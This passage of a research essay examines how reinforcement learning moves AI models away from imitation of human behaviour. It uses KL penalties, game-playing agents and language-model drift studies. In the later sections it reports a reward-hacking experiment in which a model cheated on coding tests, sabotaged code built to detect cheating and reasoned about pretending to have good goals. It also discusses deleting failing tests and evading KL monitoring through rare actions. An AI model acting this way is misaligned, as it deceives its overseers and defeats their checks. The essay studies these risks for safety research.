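0.001 · ln(10¹²) ≈ 0.028 nats.

The policy's KL divergence is small, but its average reward rises by about 1,000 or more. For almost any reasonable λ, this gain outweighs the KL penalty, even if the high scores are errors and the outcomes are no better than before. A more extreme version gets an even higher reward with an even smaller KL divergence. In the piKL solution, the sum Z of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) is infinite, so there is no best policy.

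With a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the same trick barely raises the average reward. An outcome with a probability of 10⁻¹² scores only about 7, so choosing one 0.1% of the time adds just 0.007 to the average. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed like this and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty improves the true quality of outcomes.

A search for texts with extreme scores in several reward models used to train language models gave results consistent with light-tailed errors, so it did not find the catastrophic case in the systems tested. That case also can't arise from a win-or-lose reward in a board game, because the reward has a maximum. But a bounded reward can still be wrong, and an agent can exploit a small but frequent error.

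### One unusual choice in a long answer

Even with an accurate anchor and a bounded reward, an average KL divergence can hide a rare but important choice. Suppose a language model writes answers of 10,000 tokens. At one point in each answer it always takes an action to which the anchor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, and it follows the anchor everywhere else. The KL divergence for the whole answer is

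ln(1/0.0001) = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats.

The unusual action adds 9.2 nats to the model's divergence from the anchor only once, because afterwards the model and the anchor both predict whatever would normally follow such an action. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, this is about 0.0009 nats per token. A model that made harmless changes in wording throughout the answer could have the same average and the same total.

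An unusual action by a language model might be a clever step in a proof or deleting a test that the model's program was failing. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities, so it treats these actions alike if they are equally unlikely under the anchor.

The penalty may not deter the action either. If success earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.001 per nat over the whole answer, the penalty for the action is 0.0092. Taking the action then increases the expected reward, net of the penalty, if it raises the chance of success by more than about one percentage point. If the developer instead averages the penalty over the answer's 10,000 tokens, it is 10,000 times smaller.

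The action is even harder to notice if the model takes it in only 1% of answers. That is still 100 times as often as the anchor, but the divergence is only

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats per answer.

Reversing the direction of KL doesn't solve the problem. If the model takes the unusual action 99.9% of the time and keeps the human proportions among the alternatives, KL(anchor‖policy) is 6.9 nats, which is less than KL(policy‖anchor). However, KL(anchor‖policy) would be infinite if the model gave the alternatives zero probability.

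Average divergence can also stay low when a policy loses a human habit that matters only in certain situations. Suppose a Hanabi convention applies to 2.6% of plays and the anchor follows it 95% of the time. A policy that never follows it has a divergence of 3.0 nats in those situations, but this adds only 0.08 nats to the average over all plays. Dizdarević and colleagues report average KL during training, which could be low even if an agent had lost several such conventions.

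### Replacing the anchor during training

Some developers periodically replace the anchor with the current policy. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia did this in *ProRL* (2025), a long reinforcement learning run for a language model, because the penalty was increasingly dominating training and slowing improvement. Replacing the anchor lets the policy keep improving, but the penalty no longer measures distance from the original policy.

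If the values Q are fixed, the effect is easy to calculate. The piKL solution multiplies each anchor probability by exp(Q(a)/λ) and rescales. Using the result as the next anchor multiplies it by exp(Q(a)/λ) again, so after k rounds

π_k(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(k · Q(a)/λ).

Running k rounds with a penalty of λ produces the same result as a single round with a penalty of λ/k. For example, ten rounds at λ = 1 are equivalent to one round at λ = 0.1, and 100 rounds to one at λ = 0.01.

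In the earlier example of piKL, people played three moves 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and the rarest move was the best. After one round at λ = 1, the agent plays that move 6% of the time. With a moving anchor, it plays it 25% of the time after ten rounds and almost always after 100. The policy never diverges from the current round's anchor by more than about 0.005 nats, but the final policy is 3.0 nats from human play. A training log that shows only the current penalty would not show this drift.

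A moving anchor also gives less protection against convention drift. Suppose people split 55 to 45 between two equally good options, and random variation in training shifts the policy to 60 to 40. A fixed anchor pulls it back toward 55 to 45. If the developers then replace the anchor with the current policy, 60 to 40 becomes the new standard, and later shifts in either direction start from there.

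The researchers trained the unpenalised agents in the driving and Hanabi experiments with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. This limit works like an anchor that moves with every update, which is the extreme case of a moving anchor. The agents still ended up far from human behaviour, because many small permitted steps can add up to a large change. Hu and colleagues kept the original human clone as the anchor in every round of their first stage to prevent drift away from human conventions.

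### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

More and better human data is the remedy with the most direct support. It improved the driving results up to a few hours of recordings, and it appears to explain much of the gap between 12.76 and 22.76 points in Hanabi. But no dataset can cover every new situation. DAgger addresses this problem more directly by asking people what they would do in situations the agent reaches. Li and colleagues tested that approach on software tasks, but with another language model as the teacher instead of people.

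Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor to deal with uncertain imitators. It would give an action substantial probability only if all the leading explanations of the human data did, and the agent would ask for help when those explanations disagreed. At the flooded road, the agent would ask for help because one explanation predicts turning back and the other predicts driving through. Cohen and colleagues show in theory that this avoids the failure, but they have not built a practical version.

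Capping the reward removes the heavy-tailed case, because a policy that chooses an extreme outcome 0.1% of the time can then gain at most 0.1% of the range of possible rewards from doing so. The cap does nothing about errors below it.

Another option is a different measure of distance. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan recommend the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the squared ratio of the policy's probability to the anchor's, with the anchor's probabilities as weights, and subtracts 1. This makes rare actions far more expensive:

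| Change in behaviour | KL(policy‖anchor), nats | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always taking an action that people take 90% of the time | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| Always taking a 1-in-10,000 action | 9.2 | 9,999 |
| Taking 10⁻¹² outcomes 0.1% of the time | 0.020 | About 1,000,000 |

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the measure to how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of to its action probabilities alone. They found that this reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards in four settings, including training a language model with a learned reward. But the method would also discourage rare actions that are real improvements, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

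Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that future driving agents should sometimes train with the human clone as another driver, and should practise more in scenes where other vehicles behave dangerously. They did not test either idea with their penalty.

Better monitoring takes less effort than any of these changes. For each answer, developers can record both the average and the largest per-token difference between the policy's and the anchor's log-probabilities. If the policy always chose a token that the anchor gave a 1-in-10,000 chance, the difference at that token would be 9.2. This method would miss an unusual plan spread over many tokens, each only slightly less likely than normal. Developers who move the anchor can also keep the original and measure the policy's distance from it, even after they stop using it in training.

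## How far reinforcement learning has moved language models

Researchers can measure drift in a language model much as they do in a game-playing agent, by comparing the probabilities it gives to each next token in the same text before and after reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several groups have done this for outcome-based reinforcement learning, mostly on small and medium-sized open models. On average, the training changes these probabilities only a little, and much less than supervised fine-tuning does, which is behavioural cloning on chosen answers. But the changes are concentrated in a small share of tokens, and those tokens largely determine whether an answer is right.

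Some studies start from a base model, which has only learned to predict human text. Many others start from an instruct model, which developers have already trained to answer questions and follow instructions, so their measurements leave out any drift that happened during that earlier training.

### Measured KL

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 47,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded correct final answers using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on solutions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 13.0% to 55.7%.

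In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained two smaller instruct models with GRPO for two passes through the data, using a KL penalty of weight 0.05. They estimated KL(start‖trained) from 100 test examples per task.

| Starting model | Trained on | KL measured on | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.372 |
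| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Following instructions | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Following instructions | Same task | 2.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | Same task | 70.6 | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | Following instructions | Same task | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | Same task | 34.9 | 846.6 |

The figures in the first two rows, from Huan and colleagues, are per token, since they compare token distributions. The others, from Chen and colleagues, are almost certainly totals for whole answers, because an average of 1,255 nats per token would mean that the trained model gave the starting model's words practically zero probability.

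The change looks small per token but large over a whole solution. A divergence of 0.084 nats per token is slightly less than the 0.105 nats between the always-right driver and the human drivers. Over a solution of 1,000 tokens, it adds up to 84 nats, so one model would be extremely unlikely to reproduce a typical solution from the other word for word. Many small changes in phrasing could produce the same total.

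The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain why reinforcement learning moves models less than fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter instruct model with reinforcement learning for one pass through the data, without the penalty. On chemistry questions, it matched the accuracy of fine-tuned models with a much smaller KL(start‖trained) on prompts from the new task, though the paper only plots these values. Chen and colleagues also tried GRPO without the penalty and, in all but one comparison, found about the same balance between learning the new task and losing old skills as with it.

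Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicts how much a model forgets of its other skills. A curve fitted to their language-model runs explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and one fitted to a small image-recognition experiment explained 96%. Changes in the network's weights were much worse predictors. In these experiments, reinforcement learning appeared to change only a few weights, as other researchers had reported, but only because of rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues stored the weights more precisely, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same.

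Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Their Llama model lost nothing on other tasks after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, despite a KL of 70.6. A Qwen model fine-tuned on its own correct answers to multiple-choice questions lost 14 points with a KL of only 3.0. Answers differ in length between tasks, so these totals are not fully comparable, but a small KL evidently does not guarantee that a model has kept its abilities.

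### Longer training

Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run of about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. The 1.5-billion-parameter starting model had already learned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The training rewarded mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, and raised its accuracy on the logic puzzles by 54.8 percentage points.

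This run used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001. If the penalty applies to a whole answer, 100 nats of drift lowers the reward by only 0.01, while a correct answer to a mathematics problem adds 1. The team measured KL(policy‖reference) on the model's own answers. As in ProRL, they replaced the reference several times with a recent copy of the model, so the training log does not record the total distance from the starting model.

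In the third of the eight stages, the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop. Evidently, neither the original reward nor the weak KL penalty did enough to prevent the problem. The team then added a penalty for answers that did not end properly.

Many recipes for reasoning models now weaken or drop the KL penalty. Lambert says these include the recipes for the large open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He also shows the log of a run without the penalty on OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter base model. Over about a million sampled answers, the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, while the reward kept rising. Longer training therefore need not increase KL steadily.

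### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One version used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The other used SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. For each trained model's own answers to competition mathematics problems, the paper compares that model's probabilities with the base model's at every token.

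They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their midpoint. It is the same in both directions and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If the human drivers go right 90% of the time, switching to always going right gives a divergence of about 0.04, and switching to always going left gives about 0.53.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Numerals and mathematical operators mostly stayed the same. The average change was largest near the beginning of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and rose again slightly near the end.

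Even where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's three most probable tokens over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's new top choices had a probability below 1% in the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly reordered likely tokens and occasionally promoted unlikely ones.

At about 30% of these high-divergence positions, the top choice had not changed. Together, the figures suggest that DAPO changed the top choice at no more than about one token in eight. By comparison, self-play without a penalty halved a Hanabi agent's accuracy at predicting human moves. But many tokens in a mathematical solution are nearly forced, like replies to a threat in Go, so high agreement is easier to achieve there.

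Meng and colleagues tested how much the changed tokens matter by generating answers with one model and swapping in the other model's tokens only where the two diverged strongly. They increased the number of swaps until accuracy roughly matched the other model's.

| Model writing the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Average swaps per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
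| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

The swapped tokens usually looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable to a human reader, but they changed how the rest of the solution developed. The base model could complete good solutions once the trained model had made a few choices for it. It could not have found those choices alone, because the experiment used the trained model at every step to decide where to intervene.

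So a model can become five times as accurate while most of its token probabilities barely change. Harmful behaviour could presumably change just as much without a large average divergence, as in the earlier example of one rare action in a long answer.

Meng and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through DAPO training. Its divergence from the base model increased throughout, and grew fastest at the tokens that had already changed most. Some models' written reasoning has also become less ordinary. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, mixed languages within its solutions.

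### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. Removing the failures and keeping the rest in proportion leaves A at 75% and B at 25%. This new policy always succeeds, and its KL(policy‖start) is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats.

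No other policy that always succeeds has a smaller KL. In general, if the starting model succeeds with probability p, the nearest perfect policy is ln(1/p) nats away. A model trained on someone else's solutions, all using method B, would also always succeed, but its KL would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model to match its examples, however far they are from what it does now, while on-policy training reweights answers the model already gives.

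Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, for a fixed reward of 0 or 1 and a single decision, an idealised version of policy-gradient training converges to the perfect policy nearest the starting model. They also tested the explanation by comparing four training methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method that used only the model's own correct answers kept the model close to where it started. Fine-tuning on outside answers moved it further, as did a method that used both good and bad outside answers. The distance depended mainly on whose answers the model learned from, and learning from mistakes made little difference.

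Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers still caused severe forgetting if all those answers came from the starting model, but that generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. In a simulation, however, reinforcement learning also began to erase old behaviour when the new target was far from anything the starting policy did.

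The proof assumes that each update fully matches the reweighted answers before the model samples new ones, but ordinary training takes small gradient steps. This changes the result even in the example with methods A and B. If the policy has one adjustable score per outcome, a gradient step raises the score of a correct method in proportion to how often the model already uses it. When the model reaches 99% success, it uses A in about 95% of its answers and B in 4%, instead of 75% and 25%. At 99.9% success, it uses B in only about 1%.

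Longer training can therefore keep reducing variety after accuracy has almost stopped improving, even if the reward is correct. KL barely reflects this loss. At 99% success it is about 1.02 nats, only slightly more than the 0.92 nats for the nearest perfect policy. AlphaGo's self-play network may have lost its second choices in the same way, since its reward also depended only on the final result.

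The measured distances also suggest that training moves language models further from the starting model than it needs to. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, learning to solve it every time requires only 6.9 nats of divergence over the whole answer. At 0.084 nats per token, an answer of a few hundred tokens diverges by more than that. One network has to answer every question, so training on one problem also changes its answers to others. On-policy training causes less drift than fine-tuning on outside answers, but still more than the minimum.

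### The argument applied to DNVI and Hanabi

The Diplomacy agent DNVI began as an imitation of human players and then trained by self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play. It drifted away from human-compatible play. The on-policy argument does not predict small drift in this case, because two of its conditions are not met.

The argument requires a fixed reward. In self-play, the value of a move depends on the other players, who are copies of the agent and change whenever it does. A support order that works with human allies may stop working once the copies attack elsewhere. The nearest good policy therefore changes as the other players change, so the agent can end up far from where it started even if each step is small.

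DNVI's network learned to imitate the results of a search, rather than simply reweighting its own moves according to reward. The search calculated an equilibrium among candidate moves by regret matching, which does not favour the moves the network already preferred. This resembles fine-tuning on an outside target, except that the target keeps changing.

The unpenalised Hanabi agent is a cleaner test because it started from a model trained to imitate human play and learned by PPO, an on-policy method similar to GRPO. Its accuracy in predicting human moves still halved, so on-policy sampling alone does not prevent large drift when the agent's partner learns at the same time.

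Training on mathematics fits the argument better because a program that checks the final answer applies the same rule throughout training. Training several language models together, or updating the model that judges their answers, would make the reward change in a way closer to self-play.

### Dispositions before and after training

KL on text does not measure values, character traits or willingness to deceive. Two models can write nearly identical solutions to mathematics problems and still behave differently when lying would help them. Most of the drift studies tested skills the models already had, with reassuring results for reinforcement learning. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning improved from 35.7% to 40.7% on a benchmark about recognising made-up information, while the two fine-tuned versions fell to 2.3% and 3.3%. Chen and colleagues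 found little or no loss in the quality of ordinary conversation. These benchmarks measure what a model can do when asked, so they reveal little about what it does when it could gain by cheating.

Studies of refusals come closer to measuring a disposition. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested models on five sets of adversarial prompts before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It reports that the training improved the models' reasoning and maintained or strengthened their safeguards. This suggests that outcome-based training need not weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, though that is only one disposition.

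Staying close to the starting model gives no protection against some flawed rewards, because an honest policy can be farther away than one that sometimes cheats. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 2% of the time and passes the tests by cheating 1% of the time. If the reward counts both as success, the closest policy that always passes cheats in a third of its answers, and its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats. The closest policy that always solves the task honestly is 3.9 nats away.

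The most direct experiment on dispositions is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks whose tests were known to be vulnerable to these cheats.

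The model learned to cheat, and its scores on several tests of misbehaviour worsened at the same point in training. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked it about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to have good goals.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Neither the amount of training nor the flawed reward can fully explain the other misbehaviour, since both were present in this version too. How the model learned to interpret its cheating seems to have mattered. One possible explanation is that unauthorised cheating makes the model more likely to adopt a dishonest persona,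 a kind of character it learned to imitate from text.

Both versions cheated almost every time, so their solutions to the coding tasks were probably similar, and KL measured on those solutions might not have distinguished the two versions. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such dispositions, because the researchers gave the model knowledge about cheating and chose tasks where cheating would work.

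The largest model in the KL and token studies above has 32 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the relationship between KL and forgetting is unknown at frontier scale. No public study has measured a frontier model's KL from the imitation prior across all of its reinforcement learning. None has tested a frontier model's values, character traits and willingness to deceive immediately before and after outcome-based training while controlling for errors in the reward.

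## Arguments from the game cases to language models

Without before-and-after measurements of frontier language models, forecasts about their drift rely on evidence from smaller models and game-playing AI. The table compares the main game cases with current language models.

| Case | Reward | Do human partners affect results? | Anchor during training | Reinforcement learning relative to imitation | Drift observed |
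|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, self-play stage | Win or loss | No | None | One day, after three weeks of cloning | Beat the clone in over 80% of games; change in moves not reported |
| AlphaGo Zero | Win or loss, plus search results | No | None | No imitation | Chose the professional's move about half the time |
| AlphaStar | Win or loss, plus rewards for following human plans | No | KL penalty and human plans | 44 days, after cloning | Mix of units changed; no direct measure |
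| DORA (Diplomacy) | Game score | Yes | None | No imitation | Large; ranked 32nd of 43 in a mostly human field |
| DNVI (Diplomacy) | Game score | Yes | None | Long self-play from a clone | Large |
| Diplodocus (Diplomacy) | Game score | Yes | piKL search toward a clone | Long self-play from a clone | Small, judging by its proposal network |
| Hanabi agent without a penalty | Game score | Yes | None | Long self-play from a clone | Human moves predicted fell from 67.4% to 32.7% |
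| Cicero's text generator | None | Yes | None | No reinforcement learning | None from reward |
| Language models | Mostly checked answers and graded tasks | Yes in conversation, hardly in checked tasks | Weak, moving or absent in many recipes | Growing, but developers rarely publish it | Small per token in the models tested; unknown at the frontier |

The same network in a language model has to work under conditions that were separate in the games. When a program checks the model's answer to a mathematical problem, only the result counts, as in Go. In conversation, a person has to understand the model and rely on it, as allies do in Diplomacy.

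### Which kind of drift each case shows

Go and chess mostly show reward-driven drift, as the similarity between AlphaZero's separate chess runs suggests. The simulated drivers that rushed to their destinations are another clear case.

Convention drift is clearest in DORA, because agents from two training runs each did badly among copies of the other. Hanabi is probably another case. The agent with the best average score still predicted 60.5% of human moves, so the further fall to 32.7% without a penalty did not improve the score. Part of that fall may have been a failure to find good strategies. The 2017 negotiation bots drifted in their wording, which did not affect their points as long as they reached a deal.

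In mathematics, language models' drift looks mainly reward-driven. Replacing a few percent of a base model's tokens with the trained model's choices made the base model several times as accurate, so those changes were useful. R1-Zero's mixing of languages in its reasoning looked more like convention drift, because a correct answer earned the same reward in any language.

### Human data as a temporary aid

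One argument for expecting large drift is historical. In a LessWrong discussion, Jesse Hoogland describes a recurring pattern in which developers start with imitation, add reinforcement learning, and eventually learn to do without the imitation. AlphaGo was followed by AlphaGo Zero. In Minecraft, the agent that Baker and colleagues trained from human video was followed by DreamerV3, which learned to mine diamonds without human play. Hoogland places current reasoning models at the AlphaGo stage and calls human priors "a temporary bootstrapping mechanism". Hoogland also thinks safety researchers have moved too far from the comparison with AlphaZero and will regret it.

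Developers have a practical reason to train language models beyond imitation. Wei writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation helps a model reach a success rate above zero, but that the model then does better by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

The Minecraft example is weaker than it sounds. DreamerV3 earned a reward at each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, and its developers made blocks easier to break, which removed much of the difficulty that had kept the earlier agent from learning from scratch.

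The other games fit the pattern only partly. In StarCraft II, training without human data failed, and the later projects covered here kept using it. In Diplomacy, self-play from scratch worked well in the two-player version but not in the seven-player version when the other players were people. A learner could do without human data when random play gave it something to improve on and nobody had to cooperate with it.

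Learning to write proofs from scratch fails the first of these conditions, because random text almost never contains a proof. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing machine-checkable proofs, relied heavily on reinforcement learning. But it began with a pretrained language model and practised on problems written by people, so it resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero.

Dropping human data would also not guarantee large drift in every area. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and still rediscovered much of human Go. A language model trained without human text might likewise rediscover much of human mathematics, but it would be less likely to rediscover courtesy, or honesty in cases where honesty lowers its reward.

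### Abilities that no human character has

A second argument is that a vastly superhuman system could not be enacting a human persona. A persona learned from text resembles somebody in that text, real or fictional, and no one in the text could do what such a system would do. On this view, the characters the system once imitated would have little influence on its behaviour. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, accepts that selecting a helpful persona seems to work for current models but doubts that it will keep working.

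The argument is weakest where it infers a new character from new abilities. A person can become far better at mathematics without becoming less kind. Diplodocus reached expert level in Diplomacy, and reviewers still found its play human-like. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for longer, agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one did. Greater strength need not bring an equal loss of resemblance to people, though neither result gives much evidence about abilities far beyond the human range.

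Changes in how models respond to prompts can support either side. Early language models gave better or worse answers depending on odd details of wording, as one would expect from a program that continues whatever kind of document the prompt resembles. Newer models are less sensitive to such details. This could mean that reinforcement learning has weakened the influence of human text, or equally that training has settled the model on one human-like character who understands a request however the user words it.

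### How little information a reward carries

The main argument for small drift is based on how many bits of information a model can learn from each token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the maximum for each stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human text, and it learns something from every token. Specifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but for most of pretraining the model can already guess much of what comes next, so about 3 bits per token are left to learn.

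In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole solution and then learns only whether it succeeded, which provides at most 1 bit of information on average. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token solution, and a millionth of a bit per token for a software task that takes a million tokens. The average reaches 1 bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it is only 0.08 bits, because almost every attempt fails and an expected failure provides little information.

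Suppose a developer used the same number of tokens in both stages, and each solution was 10,000 tokens long. By these figures, reinforcement learning would supply about 0.003% of the information. A model that learned so little from reward should still mostly imitate.

The chance of producing one correct answer shows the same imbalance. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 1 in 2^312 chance of writing a particular 20-token answer, so making that answer certain would take about 312 bits of information. If imitation raises the chance to one in a thousand, it has supplied about 302 of those bits. Raising the chance from there to 90% takes about 10 more. In practice, people would use the model only after that last improvement, so a small share of the information can still be worth a great deal of money.

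Long tasks can make a modest change look like a new ability. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, even though the base model could already do every step.

#### Few bits, but well aimed

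By this count, reinforcement learning should be very slow, yet a few hundred or thousand training steps often take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, suggests that the few bits it provides are effective because they all concern success at the task. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most concern things like the exact wording of a sentence and obscure the useful ones.

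Beren also explains that this works only with a strong base model, because the reward carries too little information to teach a language from nothing but enough to adjust a model that already succeeds occasionally. Developers therefore add an intermediate stage of imitation, called mid-training, on text that resembles the target task. Game agents that started from scratch needed enormous numbers of games because they had to learn everything from reward.

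AlphaGo's self-play stage is a useful check because it also learned from one result per game. Its 1.28 million games carried at most 1.28 million bits. The human moves used for cloning carried up to 8 bits each, for a total of up to about 235 million. Self-play used less than 1% as much information, yet it produced a network that beat the clone in four games out of five. This fits Beren's account well and shows that a low bit count does not imply a small effect on results.

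AlphaGo Zero, DORA and DNVI, the agents that learned most freely without human guidance, were trained to reproduce the output of a search. This gave them far more information than a language model gets from a verdict of right or wrong. A reader commenting on an article by Dwarkesh put the amount at hundreds of bits per game for AlphaGo, though the reader's description fits AlphaGo Zero.

This difference could shrink. A developer can let a model solve a problem with hints, remove the hints, and train the model to reproduce the solution unaided. The model then learns from every token of that solution, as AlphaGo Zero learned from every move. The Oxford Martin article also points out that scoring partial success would provide more information, and that all its figures are upper limits, which real training may not reach in either stage.

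#### How many bits a disposition needs

Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which country Paris is in, and these have little to do with whether it lies. Changing a disposition such as honesty might take very few bits. Suppose pretraining produces a model that plays an honest assistant 99% of the time and a dishonest one 1% of the time. Reversing those odds means changing them by a factor of 99 × 99, or about 9,800, which takes about 13 bits. A training run that samples a million answers could supply up to a million bits.

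Beren notes that a small change in a large model's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour. He also sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong, in which case the few well-targeted bits of information it provides would train the model toward the error.

Still, the bit count favours imitation in one way. Pretraining teaches patterns of motivation as well as facts. A model trained only on human text will often continue "I'm cold" with the speaker putting on a coat, and a model with tools can act on the same kind of expectation. Reinforcement learning provides too few bits to build a complete set of motives from nothing, so it probably selects among the existing ones and distorts them. Bit counts can't show how far it distorts them.

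### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), proposes an account of this selection in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training (all the training that follows) mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user of an AI product is dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

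The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats post-training as updating on evidence. Pretraining gives a probability to each possible character for the Assistant. When training rewards a response y to an input x, it raises the probability of characters who would give that response:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona).

The result is still a distribution over characters, which the prompt can shift further. One predicts how the product will behave by asking what the Assistant would do.

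This rule separates a change in actions from a change in disposition. The example below uses the model that starts with a 99% chance of an honest Assistant and a 1% chance of a dishonest one. For simplicity, one rewarded example counts as full evidence, and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Rewarded action | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest | Probability of a dishonest Assistant afterwards | KL of always taking this action, nats |
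|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but valid step in a proof | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.2 |
| Deleting a failing test | 0.01% | 10% | 91% | 6.8 |
| Deleting a test when the prompt permits it | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.7 |

The unusual proof step moves the model furthest from its imitation prior but is no evidence about its character. Deleting the test produces a smaller KL divergence but almost reverses the odds that the model is honest. If the prompt permits deletion, the same action is no longer evidence of dishonesty. This matches the effect of permitting the cheats in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

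#### Evidence and limits

Other experiments fit this account. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use old-fashioned names for birds and then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. Researchers also examined the internal features of a version of GPT-4o that narrow training had made broadly malicious. The feature that most strongly controlled this behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned from text.

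The account allows for new skills. No character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model learns that format in post-training. On this view, it learns that the *Assistant* knows the format, and the Assistant's character doesn't have to change. Reward could then make the model drift toward better methods, however unusual, while its persona stayed stable.

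Marks and colleagues think post-training is more than selection. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes and a harmful one it dislikes. In one version, the model continued the message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure predictor of text would not favour either side of the coin, so post-training had changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant.

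They also describe how a model could deceive people without enacting any deceptive character. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob honestly doesn't know, and Alice never answers the question, but the user still gets a false impression.

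The Diplomacy agent DNVI-NPU drifted from human play during self-play, even though a network trained to imitate human players proposed all its moves. This is a partial precedent for language models, since a model that selects among human-like characters could drift in the same way.

StarCraft raises a different doubt, about whether a persona would keep its influence through long reinforcement learning. AlphaStar's z, the summary of one person's plan, works somewhat like a persona because it specifies which kind of player the network should imitate. In the smaller project by Han and colleagues, long reinforcement learning weakened z's control over the choice among human plans, until changing z had little effect on what the main agent did. But the agent had a single goal, and training often gave it no reward for following z, so the result shows only that such control can weaken and doesn't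 predict that it will in language models.

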